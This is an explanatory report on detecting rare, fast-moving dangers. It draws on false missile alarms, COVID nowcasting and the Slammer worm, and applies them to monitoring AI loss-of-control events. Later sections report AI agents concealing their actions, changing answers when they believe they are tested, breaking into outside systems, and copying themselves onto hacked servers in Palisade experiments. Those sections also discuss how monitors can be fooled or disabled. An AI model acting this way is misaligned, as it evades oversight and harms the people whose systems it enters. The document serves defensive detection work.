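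Forden and colleagues' best guess is that sunlight caused the false alarm. The satellite, the sun and a missile field in Montana were in line that night, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors.

### Thousands of conferences and no attack

Hart and Goldwater's figures show how ordinary doubtful data were:

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
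| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |

The conferences averaged more than four a day in 1979 and about 12 a day in 1980. Of the 3,850 conferences, 147 (about 4%) concerned a possible threat. The same 18 months had four threat assessment conferences, and there had never been a missile attack conference. Two of the four were for the alarms of November 9 and June 3. A falling rocket body prompted another in October 1979, and a Soviet training launch that seemed for a while to be heading toward North America prompted one in March 1980.

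Later counts differ slightly. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on June 6. This is probably a mistake, since Brown's memo and NORAD's timeline mention only a missile display conference that day. Marsh's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), counts six false alarms at NORAD from 1978 to 1980. GAO told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that false events "have not stopped".

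Marsh attributes the growing number of conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the rise in 1980 doesn't show that the system was getting worse.

### Why a second sensor helps, and when it doesn't

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. Each of two sensors detects 95% of attacks and falsely reports an attack on one day in 1,000.

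| What the sensors report | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| One reports an attack, nobody has checked the other | 0.1% |
| One reports an attack, the other (independent) does not | 0.005% |
| Both report an attack, and their faults are independent | 47% |
| Both report an attack, but half of the first sensor's false alarms also set off the second | 0.2% |

If the two sensors are independent, a second report multiplies the odds of an attack by 950, because the second sensor is 950 times as likely to report an attack on a day with one as on a day without one. If they share a fault, so that whatever causes a false report from the first also causes one from the second half the time, the second report only about doubles the odds.

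In November 1979 three command centers saw the same attack, but their agreement was no evidence that it was real, because all three were displaying the same simulated data. In June 1980 the screens outside NORAD also shared a fault, but the faulty chip altered their messages at random, and officers noticed that the screens disagreed. If the chip had failed in the same way on every line, the false alarm would have been more convincing. Petrov's alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks, but these presumably all examined the same satellite's signal, and sunlight had caused all five apparent launches.

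Both countries responded by adding equipment that would fail in different ways from the original. The Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite to watch the missile fields from another angle. NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

Marsh writes that lowering the chance of missing an attack always raises the chance of a false alarm. This is true of a single sensor with an adjustable threshold, but a second, independent sensor eases the trade-off because the first can stay sensitive while the second catches its false alarms.

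Two AI monitors that run on the same model and read the same log are more like two screens fed by one computer than two independent sources. It would be better to pair a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning with a record of network traffic kept on a machine the agent can't reach.

### How likely must an event be before acting?

Let p be the probability that the event is real. Let C be the cost of acting when nothing is wrong, and L the loss that acting would avert if the event is real, minus the cost of the action itself. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × L. It is better to act when

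p × L > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's runs, 4% of alerts were true, which is above this threshold, so every alert would justify a pause. The 3% threshold for Israel's mobilization was based on the same reasoning.

For a missile launch, the balance is reversed, and C is larger than L. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, so C is extremely large. L is smaller than it first appears, because a launch does not stop the missiles already on their way. It mainly saves the country's own missiles from destruction on the ground, which matters less if submarines can still retaliate. If C is 1,000 times L, the threshold is 99.9%. In the example above, the probability reached only 47% with two independent sensors.

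Some planners put more weight on L. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, quoted by the National Security Archive (2019), called firing on warning "the best military answer" to submarine missiles aimed at American launch sites. Marsh's model suggests that launching on warning would make accidental nuclear war significantly more likely than launching only under attack would.

Starting bomber engines has much milder consequences, and Hart and Goldwater defended it as a prudent step. SAC did it even when it knew the data were ambiguous. But when journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and raise their own, an official could not assure them that this wouldn't start a chain reaction. C therefore has to include how other people interpret the action.

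Pausing an AI test causes little disruption and is easy to undo, and nobody outside the company is likely to see it as a threat. The threshold for pausing should therefore be very low, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule is consistent with that. The threshold would be higher for switching off a model that hospitals or banks depend on.

The rule also assumes that the choice is between acting now and never acting. If better evidence will arrive before the deadline, it makes sense to wait before doing something irreversible. There is little reason to delay pausing a test, since staff can look at the evidence while the test is stopped.

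### Will people ignore or disable cheap pauses?

With a threshold of 1%, staff would pause tests for alerts that are false 99 times in 100. They may stop taking the alerts seriously, or switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting their work. American officials had a similar worry about missile alarms. After the November alarm, Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one, though no real attack ever tested whether they would.

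The threshold rule can include this harm as N, the damage each false alarm does by making people slower to believe the next one. The total harm of acting wrongly is then C + N. With C at 1, N at 4 and L at 100, the threshold rises from about 1% to about 5%, which is still low. But if N were 100, the threshold would be about 50%, and most doubtful alerts would not justify a pause. Nobody seems to have measured N for AI tests, so it makes sense to keep N small.

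An organization can scale its response to the strength of the warning. The missile conferences did this reasonably well, since duty officers took about 3,850 calls in 18 months and senior officers took only four. SAC also raised its standard for alerting bomber crews after June 1980. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from that July, SAC would now wait until NORAD expressed some confidence in the warning or data came directly from the sensors. An AI company could cut off one agent's network access on a weak alert, pause the whole test on a stronger one, and stop every copy of the model only on strong evidence.

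Grading has risks too, because each level takes time and the response to a real event can stall between levels. The first step should therefore disrupt little and take effect before anyone discusses the next. Consulting senior people should not automatically trigger further action, which is what happened on June 3. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who respond to it. A similar separation would help at an AI company, because the team running a test has an interest in calling the alert false.

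Automatic pauses deal with neglect more directly. If software stops the test, a tired employee can't ignore the alert, and people only have to decide whether to restart. Automation suits actions that are easy to undo, such as pausing a test, but not launching missiles. Automatic pauses also need testing. After June 3, NORAD installed an automatic interrupt to block false messages, but it failed to block them on June 6. Because staff can disable an automatic pause, the company should record who did it and why, and set the pause to be re-enabled automatically after a fixed time.

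Published and audited alarm rates would show whether the monitors work well and whether people still respond to them. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false warnings that came from its own computers and communications. Its spokesmen estimated two or three a year, but the faulty chip alone caused three in ten days. A useful record would include every alert, its cause, the time until someone responded, and any override. It should also include changes in the criteria for an alert, or a jump like the one in 1980 will be hard to interpret.

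Someone also has to read the record. Congress had recommended quarterly reports on the modernization of the warning system, but in 1985 GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting them.

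## January 2020: estimating an epidemic from late and partial reports

When an alarm turns out to be real, people still have to work out how large the event is, usually from late and incomplete reports. By January 16, 2020, Chinese authorities had confirmed 41 cases of a new coronavirus in Wuhan, most of them linked to one seafood market. The next day, five epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that the city had about 1,700 cases. They based their estimate on three infected travelers whom doctors had found in Thailand and Japan, rather than on the official count.

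### From three travelers to 1,723 cases

If one in ten people leaving a stadium uses the north gate, and 50 people come out through it, about 500 people have left. *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues, 2020) applied the same reasoning to Wuhan's airport. Its equivalent of the one-in-ten figure was the chance that an infected person would fly abroad and be diagnosed there.

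About 3,301 people a day flew abroad from the airport, which served some 19 million people. The chance that any one of them flew on a given day was therefore

3,301 / 19,000,000 = 0.0001737, or about 1 in 5,756

An infected person had about ten days in which to fly, because a hospital would normally detect the illness ten days after infection. Over ten days the chance is 0.001737, or about 1 in 576. Each case found abroad therefore stands for about 576 cases in total, and three of them give

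3 / 0.001737 = 1,727

The published estimate is 1,723, apparently because the statistical model leaves out the three exported cases themselves.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 427 to 4,471 cases. Doctors abroad had found three infected travelers. On average, they would have found 0.7 if Wuhan had had 427 cases and about eight if it had had 4,471, so finding three would have been surprising in either case. The range is wide, but even its low end is ten times the official count.

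The estimate depended on very few travelers. In a first version, published on January 16, Imai and colleagues estimated 1,149 cases from only two exported cases. The third traveler raised that estimate by half. The team also calculated that a single traveler would have implied 574 cases, with a range of 31 to 2,530. That range includes the official count of 41, so with one traveler they could not have ruled out that the count was complete.

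Imai and colleagues recommended testing all patients hospitalized with pneumonia in Wuhan and in well-connected Chinese cities for the virus. They also warned against ruling out sustained spread between people. Exposure at a single market could explain 41 cases much more easily than the estimated 1,700, so the estimate was evidence about how the virus was spreading as well as how many people had it.

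### How good were the inputs?

Imai and colleagues recalculated the estimate with one input changed at a time.

| Change | Estimated cases | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,723 | 427 to 4,471 |
| Two exported cases instead of three | 1,149 | 190 to 3,549 |
| Four exported cases | 2,298 | 712 to 5,341 |
| Airport serves 11 million people | 996 | 246 to 2,586 |
| Eight-day window | 2,155 | 535 to 5,590 |

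The passenger figure, probably the most reliable input, came from 2018 airline data, which Imai and colleagues adjusted with 2016 data because the usual Chinese New Year rush had not yet begun. The 19 million figure was the population of the whole metropolitan area, compared with 11 million for the city.

The ten-day window was less certain. It allowed five or six days from infection to symptoms. Nobody had measured that time for the new virus, so the team used the figure for two related diseases, SARS and MERS. The remaining four or five days were the time from symptoms to hospital, which had been three days for one traveler and seven for another.

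Some of the other assumptions could have made the estimate too low or too high. The true number was higher if infected travelers flew home before anyone diagnosed them. It was lower if people flew abroad to seek treatment, or if the infection was more common among richer people, who fly more. The published range covers only chance variation in how many infected people flew, so the real uncertainty was wider.

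The count of three was probably too low as well. *Estimating the number of undetected COVID-19 cases among travellers from mainland China* gives a later estimate that countries outside China had missed about 70% of the cases exported from Wuhan. If the three detected cases were 30% of those exported, the total was ten, and the estimate for Wuhan rises to about 5,800. Some of the added cases would be mild, though, and Imai and colleagues were estimating only cases serious enough for hospital. Later modeling that included milder infections put the total in Wuhan between January 1 and 22 at about 21,000.

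A second team used the same method in *The Extent of Transmission of Novel Coronavirus in Wuhan, China, 2020*. Its travel data imply about 3,600 passengers a day, close to Imperial's figure, and it used a 12.5-day window. With those inputs, each exported case stands for about 420 cases instead of Imperial's 576. The comparison is a useful check on the passenger numbers but doesn't test the size of the airport's catchment population, because both teams used 19 million.

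The method was much worse at measuring growth. Imperial's second report, also called *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (2020), raised the estimate to 4,000 cases by January 18, with a range of 1,000 to 9,700. By then doctors had found seven exported cases. The second report warned against concluding from the two estimates that the outbreak had more than doubled in six days, because there were still few exported cases and some had been counted late.

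### Correcting for reports that have not arrived

The Wuhan method gets around missing reports by using case counts from somewhere else. The other main kind of nowcasting corrects the local count for reports that haven't arrived yet. Suppose a health office has received reports of 18, 14 and 8 cases for the last three weeks, which looks like a decline. The office can check whether it is one because it knows from older weeks, whose reports are now complete, how quickly reports usually come in.

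| Week in which people fell ill | Reports so far | Share that has normally arrived | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks ago | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| Last week | 14 | 70% | 20 |
| This week | 8 | 40% | 20 |

Nothing has changed in the epidemic itself. The apparent decline comes entirely from the reporting delay, and an uncorrected chart would show a similar decline every week, even if the epidemic were growing slowly.

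People care most about the latest week, but its estimate is the least certain. Even if the 40% is exactly right, the estimate of 20 has a standard error of about 5.5 from chance alone, compared with 1.5 for the oldest week. If the true share is 30%, the eight reports imply about 27 cases and the disease is spreading. If the share is 60%, they imply about 13 cases and the disease is receding.

Delays can also change during an event. Suppose news of the outbreak makes doctors report faster, so that 60% of reports arrive in the first week. The office then receives 12 reports instead of eight, divides by the old 40%, and announces 30 cases when there are still 20. If an overwhelmed laboratory slows reports instead, the office underestimates the number of cases, which is more dangerous because it hides growth.

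Statisticians have built models to deal with some of this. Höhle and an der Heiden (2014) developed one using a 2011 German outbreak of dangerous *E. coli* bacteria. Their Bayesian model gives a range of likely totals instead of one number and allows the delays to change over time. Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing, a method from McGough and colleagues (2020), estimates the delays and the course of the epidemic together. It assumes that neighboring weeks resemble each other, so one odd week of reports does not move the estimate too far.

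### How nowcasts performed

Germany's data during the COVID-19 pandemic were a hard test of these methods. From November 2021, the authorities based restrictions on the number of people hospitalized with the virus each week. But as *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* explains, the official figure assigned each patient to the day a local health office registered the infection. Someone whose infection was registered on November 1 and who went to hospital on November 12 was added to the figure for November 1. The figure for any recent day was therefore far too low, partly because some of the people it would eventually include had not yet become seriously ill.

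Incomplete counts delay a response that is triggered by a threshold. Suppose restrictions begin at 6 reported cases per 100,000 people, but the latest figure includes only 60% of the cases that will eventually be counted. The restrictions will not begin until the real rate has reached 10.

*Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared eight methods that independent teams ran every day from November 22, 2021 to April 29, 2022. The teams submitted their estimates at the time, so nobody could adjust a method after seeing the final counts. The nowcasts removed much of the error that reporting delays caused. Most were still slightly too low, because the teams underestimated how many reports would arrive very late, and nearly all gave uncertainty ranges that were too narrow. For the most recent days, the average of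 all the nowcasts was more accurate than any single one.

The very late reports also made it hard to determine the correct figures. *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts*, a later analysis of the same nowcasts, used the figures as of February 8, 2024, more than 21 months after the comparison ended.

Google Flu Trends did much worse. It used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness, so it didn't have to wait for doctors' reports. Google's engineers had chosen its search terms by comparing 50 million candidates with only 1,152 data points from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, so some were bound to match by chance. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which matched because basketball is also played in winter. The first version then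 missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season.

Google revised the system that year, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. In early 2013 it estimated more than twice as many doctor visits as the CDC did. One likely reason is that Google's search engine had started suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both changes probably led more people who didn't have the flu to search for it.

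| Method | Average error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Projection from older CDC reports | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Simply projecting forward from old CDC reports was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Combining the two was about 25% more accurate than using the old reports alone, so the search data still had some value. But the combination worked because slow, reliable figures kept arriving to correct the fast ones. The German teams had such figures too, as hospital reports eventually came in.

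### What would count as an exported case for AI?

The three travelers were useful because people outside China's reporting system had found them and because Imai and colleagues could estimate the chance of finding them. The closest equivalent for AI is a report from an outside organization that has noticed an AI agent in its systems. Hugging Face made such a report in July 2026, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

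Security agencies already collect reports of intrusions, and CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, included that summer's OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in one of its threat summaries. But only the OpenAI incident is like an exported case. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own logs, so adding them to the calculation would be like adding patients in Wuhan to the count of travelers.

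Suppose, using invented figures, that one loss-of-control event in ten reaches an outside organization, and that one in five of those organizations notices the event, recognizes that an AI agent is involved, and reports it. Each event then has a 2% chance of leading to an outside report, so three reports suggest about 150 events. The statistical method used for Wuhan gives a range of roughly 40 to 390.

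The 2% is a guess. In the Wuhan estimate, the alternative values for the catchment and the window changed the answer by less than a factor of two. Here, the chance of a report could easily be ten times lower, which would mean 1,500 events. The 2026 cases suggest this chance is low, since few of the outsiders affected realized they were dealing with an AI agent. Even with a 2% chance, having no reports would be consistent with as many as 148 events.

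Agents that break into other companies are also an unrepresentative sample of agents that escape control. They are probably better at hacking, and a model that quietly misuses its own developer's computers would never appear in the count. A developer could avoid this problem by choosing runs at random for close inspection, because it would then know each run's exact chance of being selected. But a small sample would probably miss events as rare as Anthropic's.

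The estimate also depends on what is counted. Imai and colleagues could treat the travelers as roughly independent, but the hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face attack shared a message board, as investigators eventually learned. Three victims may be evidence of three separate failures or of only one. Responders would have to link the reports, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did by comparing credentials, and count events before estimating how many they have missed.

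### How late do AI incidents surface?

To correct for delays, an analyst needs to know when past incidents happened and when somebody recognized them. The summer of 2026 provides six such delays:

- up to three days at the AI Security Institute
- nine days from the first loss of Hugging Face's data to OpenAI's recognition
- about three months for three of Anthropic's incidents
- six to eight months for Anthropic's fourth.

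Two of the six incidents came to light within a month. If that share is typical, three known incidents from the past month imply nine in total. But two in six is consistent with a true share from 4% to 78%, which would put the total between about four and 70. Four of the six delays also come from a single company's search of its records.

The six delays are also probably shorter than is typical. An incident from early 2026 that takes two years to find cannot be among them yet, so averaging the delays seen so far will give too low a figure. Most of the German teams made the same mistake, even though they had far more data.

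Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that incidents can take days, weeks or months to enter a public database. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported that editors of the AI Incident Database, one such database, added 148 entries from May through July 2026, but some of those incidents may be much older.

A large backlog could distort such counts badly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior by AI models. If the companies published even 1% of those in one week, the public count would jump by hundreds without any change in how AI systems behaved. Databases could guard against this by recording three dates for each incident (when it began, when someone recognized it and when the report arrived) along with how people found it. After a year or two, statisticians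 could begin to estimate reporting delays from these records.

### How much of a fivefold rise is a rise in reporting?

The best available series comes from Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They searched 3.4 million posts from the social network X for covert scheming by AI systems and related behavior, such as ignoring instructions. Each post mentioned AI alongside a problem or an alarmed reaction and contained an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of the posts, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026.

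The first 32 days had 65 incidents and the last 32 had 319, which is 4.9 times as many. This is far too large a difference to be chance. But a statistical test of this kind cannot show whether AI systems misbehaved more often or people reported more of what they saw. The count is a product of three things:

reported incidents = agent sessions × incidents per session × share of incidents that someone posts with good evidence

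Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for the last of these by comparing incidents with posts. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold over the same period, so incidents per post still nearly tripled. They also fitted a trend to the daily incident counts, which grew by about 47% a month. When they controlled for the volume of posts about scheming and of negative posts about AI, growth fell to about 27% a month. More talk about AI therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole rise.

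The rise may still come mostly from more reporting and more use. People can get better at documenting scheming without discussing it more, and they may have become better at posting the screenshots that earn a high score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts, so slightly better evidence could have lifted many reports to the threshold. Use of agents was also growing. A popular open-source agent, OpenClaw, came out in November 2025, and several companies released stronger coding models during the period. If agent use grew 2.9-fold and reporting grew 1.7-fold, together they would explain the entire rise even if each session was as safe as before, but nobody outside the companies knows how many sessions there were.

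Errors by the scoring model are a less likely explanation. The researchers compared its scores with human scores on only 52 posts, too few to detect a small error rate among 183,420. But if the model wrongly accepted a fixed share of posts, false incidents would have grown only 1.7-fold, as the posts did, and would have made the rise in incidents look smaller than it was.

A few incidents appear more than once or in the wrong month. The researchers counted five posts about the coding company Replit as five incidents, although they described one as a later report of a database deletion already on the list. That deletion appears to be the one from July 2025, three months before the study began. These errors hardly affect the total, but they show that the series dates incidents by when people post about them, which may be long after the event.

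The Centre has continued counting. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the Centre recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July. The July figure is nearly double June's but slightly below the 319 for the 32 days to March 12. If the earlier growth of 47% a month had continued, July would have had about 1,900. Changes in what people chose to post, or in how the Centre searched, seem at least as likely to explain the fall and rise as changes in AI agents, which are unlikely to have become half as troublesome between March and June and then twice as troublesome in July. News of the Hugging Face attack in the middle of July may well have prompted people to look more closely at their own agents. The Centre could test this by comparing the days before July 16 with the days after.

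Other counts, such as METR's catalogue of 44 cases, do not settle the matter because they measure different things. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses news articles to count AI incidents and hazards of every kind. It notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. By contrast, incidents have risen as a share of posts on X.

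The X series is probably best used as Google Flu Trends should have been, as a fast signal continually corrected against a slower, more reliable source. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest something similar, and say that a sudden spike should prompt an investigation. The slower source would have to be the developers' own monitoring records, including the number of sessions.

### A subject that can react

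Unlike a virus, an AI system might change its behavior because people are counting cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found transcripts in which models wrongly concluded that they were being tested and adjusted their answers. They also found agents that concealed what they had done. A model that can hide its actions from a user could also keep them out of the user's screenshots, though neither finding is evidence that a model has tried to evade this particular count.

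Concealment would mislead a nowcast badly, because it could make a rise in incidents look like a fall. Suppose 100 incidents occur in a month and people notice 10% of them, so analysts receive ten reports and correctly estimate 100. In a later month, incidents double to 200, but the agents have become better at hiding and people notice only 4%. Analysts now receive eight reports, divide by the old 10%, and estimate 80 incidents, so they announce a 20% fall.

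People may also report less, as users stop posting about behavior that no longer surprises them or a company tells its staff not to share transcripts. The only good protection is to keep measuring the share of incidents that people notice, for instance by planting test incidents. Even then, the correction works only while reports arrive faster than the event grows. Epidemiologists could usefully revise their Wuhan estimate after five days, but self-copying software can spread around the world in minutes.

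## The Slammer worm of 2003 and the detection of escaped AI copies

On January 25, 2003, a computer worm called Slammer reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect within ten minutes. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. Researchers' monitors recorded Slammer from its first minutes, but it had almost finished spreading before anyone blocked it. An escaped AI system would be a very different program, but every delay would also make it harder to contain.

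### How Slammer spread and who saw it

Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software about six months after Microsoft released a patch for it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that each infected machine sent copies of the worm to random internet addresses at an average of about 4,000 a second. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into one packet of data, so the sender never had to wait for a reply.

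In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. After about three minutes, growth slowed because the worm's traffic was clogging the networks. Slammer carried no destructive code, but the congestion disrupted cash machines, airline flights and the terminals at an emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington.

The monitors watched addresses that no machine used. Nobody has a good reason to contact such an address, so almost all traffic to it comes from a mistake or a program looking for targets. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that their monitors effectively covered about one internet address in 16,000. A machine sending 4,000 random probes a second would therefore hit a monitored address about every four seconds. Multiplying the number of probes they saw by 16,000 gave an estimate for the whole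 internet, much as epidemiologists estimated Wuhan's cases from a few travelers.

The monitors showed only when an infected machine first probed a watched address, not when it became infected, and nobody ever found the first infected machine. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in half an hour. This is a minimum, because a mistake in the worm's random-number generator kept some copies from ever probing the watched addresses.

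Within an hour, many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic. Conditions were ideal for blocking because little important traffic needed the port the worm used. This relieved the congestion but didn't limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected.

### What a minute's delay costs

While growth is exponential, a delay multiplies the number of infected machines by

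2^(delay / doubling time)

With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, Slammer would grow by a factor of 2^(60/8.5), or about 133, during a one-minute delay. The doubling time is uncertain by one second, so the factor could be anywhere from 80 to 256. If responders had learned of the worm when it had infected 100 machines and had needed one minute to block it, about 13,000 machines would have been infected by then. With a two-minute delay, nearly every vulnerable machine would have been infected.

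Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes, so it would have grown by only 2% during a one-minute delay in responding and roughly tripled during a one-hour delay. People could respond usefully while it spread, but Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defenses could limit a worm as fast as Slammer.

### Looking for steady growth

An automatic defense needs a way to tell a worm from ordinary noise. The obvious indicator is a high count of suspicious probes, but many harmless faults cause a burst of traffic. Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, proposed looking for a steady growth rate instead. In this invented example, an alarm set at 150 probes goes off two intervals earlier for the harmless fault than for the worm:

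| Interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes from a worm | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Probes from a faulty program | 20 | 200 | 210 | 190 | 205 |

The worm's probe count grows by 100% in each interval. The faulty program's probe count grows by 900%, then by 5%, and then shrinks by 10%, so it has no stable growth rate.

In the proposed system, monitors around the internet send their counts to a warning center. When the count stays above a threshold for several intervals in a row, the center starts a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements. The filter updates its estimate of the growth rate after each interval. If the estimate settles around a positive number, the center declares a worm. If it keeps swinging or settles around zero, the center treats the traffic as noise.

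The center also has to correct its count of infected machines, because monitors take a while to notice each one. The correction is a form of nowcasting:

machines infected ≈ machines seen so far + (newly seen machines / chance of seeing a given infected machine in one interval)

In a simulation of Code Red, each infected machine sent 358 probes a minute and the monitors covered one address in 4,096, so the chance of detecting a given infected machine in any one minute was about 8%. If the monitors had already detected 1,000 machines and then detected 100 new ones in the next minute, the estimated total would be about 2,200 infected machines.

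The growth rate also gives an early estimate of how large the outbreak could get. Early on, each infected machine infects others at a rate equal to its probes per second times the share of all 4.3 billion addresses that are vulnerable. Slammer's doubling time implies that each machine caused about 0.08 new infections a second. At 4,000 probes a second, that means roughly 88,000 vulnerable machines, which is consistent with the 74,856 that the monitors saw.

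Zou and colleagues found that their method could detect the simulated Code Red when it had infected between 1% and 2% of vulnerable machines, 199 to 223 minutes after it started, and the simulated Slammer at about 1%, after 45 seconds. Going from 1% to half of all vulnerable machines takes about 6.6 doublings. Responders would therefore have had around two and a half hours before the simulated Code Red reached half of them, but only about 50 seconds for Slammer, which is enough time for an automatic filter to act but not for a phone call.

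These results come from fairly favorable simulations. Zou and colleagues had no data on the background noise for Slammer, so they assumed it was as small and steady as the noise for Code Red. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about false alarms. The method still needs a count threshold to start the filter, and somebody has to choose the interval length before knowing how fast the worm spreads. The simulations used one-minute intervals for Code Red and one-second intervals for Slammer.

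The method would probably have missed the attack on Hugging Face, where activity fell sharply one day and jumped the next, a pattern much more like the faulty program's than the worm's.

### Can AI systems copy themselves?

The evidence that AI systems can replicate has become much stronger since 2024. That year, METR described the threat of "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources, copy themselves and avoid shutdown. In 2025, Black and colleagues published RepliBench, which separately tests the skills this would require, such as obtaining computing power and exfiltrating model weights. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But nobody had asked a model to do all the steps in a row.

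In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told each model to break into a named server, copy a set of weights and the accompanying software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

Qwen3.6-27B, an open model small enough to run on a single high-end chip, copied itself in 33% of runs. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs.

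In one test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, the new copy broke into one in Finland, and the next copy broke into one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

The servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had a deliberate flaw, no defenses, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The researchers also gave the models the servers' addresses. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers on the real internet is probably the main obstacle. But the strongest models they tested date from early 2026, so the success rates are probably out of date.

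*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, still calls the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" and conflicting. It weighs RepliBench against another 2025 study, by Pan and colleagues, in which the model already had access to the target machine. The review objects that neither study showed sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles. In the Palisade chain, the copies went on to make further copies, which partly addresses this objection, but the obstacles were still not realistic.

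Models that can replicate also do not necessarily try to. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as success on its replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up a release, and Anthropic dropped it from the list of capabilities that trigger a particular level of safeguards.

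### Where the comparison with a worm fails

Slammer was the same few hundred bytes on every machine, so one simple filter could block it. AI agents vary what they do, which makes it hard to write a filter that matches every copy. In the Palisade experiments, the copies moved their files and set themselves up differently from run to run.

An escaped copy also may not multiply quickly, or at all. A growth detector works only when many copies are doing the same countable thing, so it would miss a single copy running on one rented server. Slammer was easy to notice but spread too fast to stop in time. A slow AI copy could be hard to notice, though people would have days to act if they knew about it.

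The biggest difference is hardware. Slammer could run on any unpatched machine with the right database software, but a capable AI model needs GPUs (the specialized chips that run large models) and enough space for its weights. Few servers on the public internet have suitable GPUs. The larger Qwen model that Palisade tested takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer's packet.

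Scarce hardware limits how many copies there can be, but they might still reach that limit quickly. Making each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade tests. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a third of attempts succeeded, the number of copies would double about every 2.4 hours. At that rate, if only 500 servers in the world were both suitable and vulnerable, the copies could occupy most of them in about a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

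### What a copy would leave behind

A copy's needs are the best guide to where to look for it.

| Need | Possible trace | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unusual reading of the weight files, a very large outgoing transfer | The developer |
| Computing power | Sudden heavy GPU use, a model server that nobody installed | The cloud company or the machine's owner |
| Money | Odd charges to a cloud account, use of stolen payment details | Banks and cloud billing staff |
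| Communication | Regular connections between machines with no business together | Network operators |

Only the first two needs are unavoidable. A copy on a hacked server has no bills to pay, although the break-in leaves traces. The copies in the Palisade tests ran without an outside connection once they had their files. The developer's logs also don't help with an open model, because its weights are already public.

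All these traces have harmless explanations too. Air and colleagues note that AI companies routinely move large models and start new servers for them. An alarm for transfers would therefore often be false unless staff registered planned transfers in advance, as NORAD did with its test in March 1980.

### Slowing the transfer

Model weights are large files that take time to transfer, which gives the developer an advantage that nobody had against Slammer. Transferring one terabyte takes about 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes a second, and about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second.

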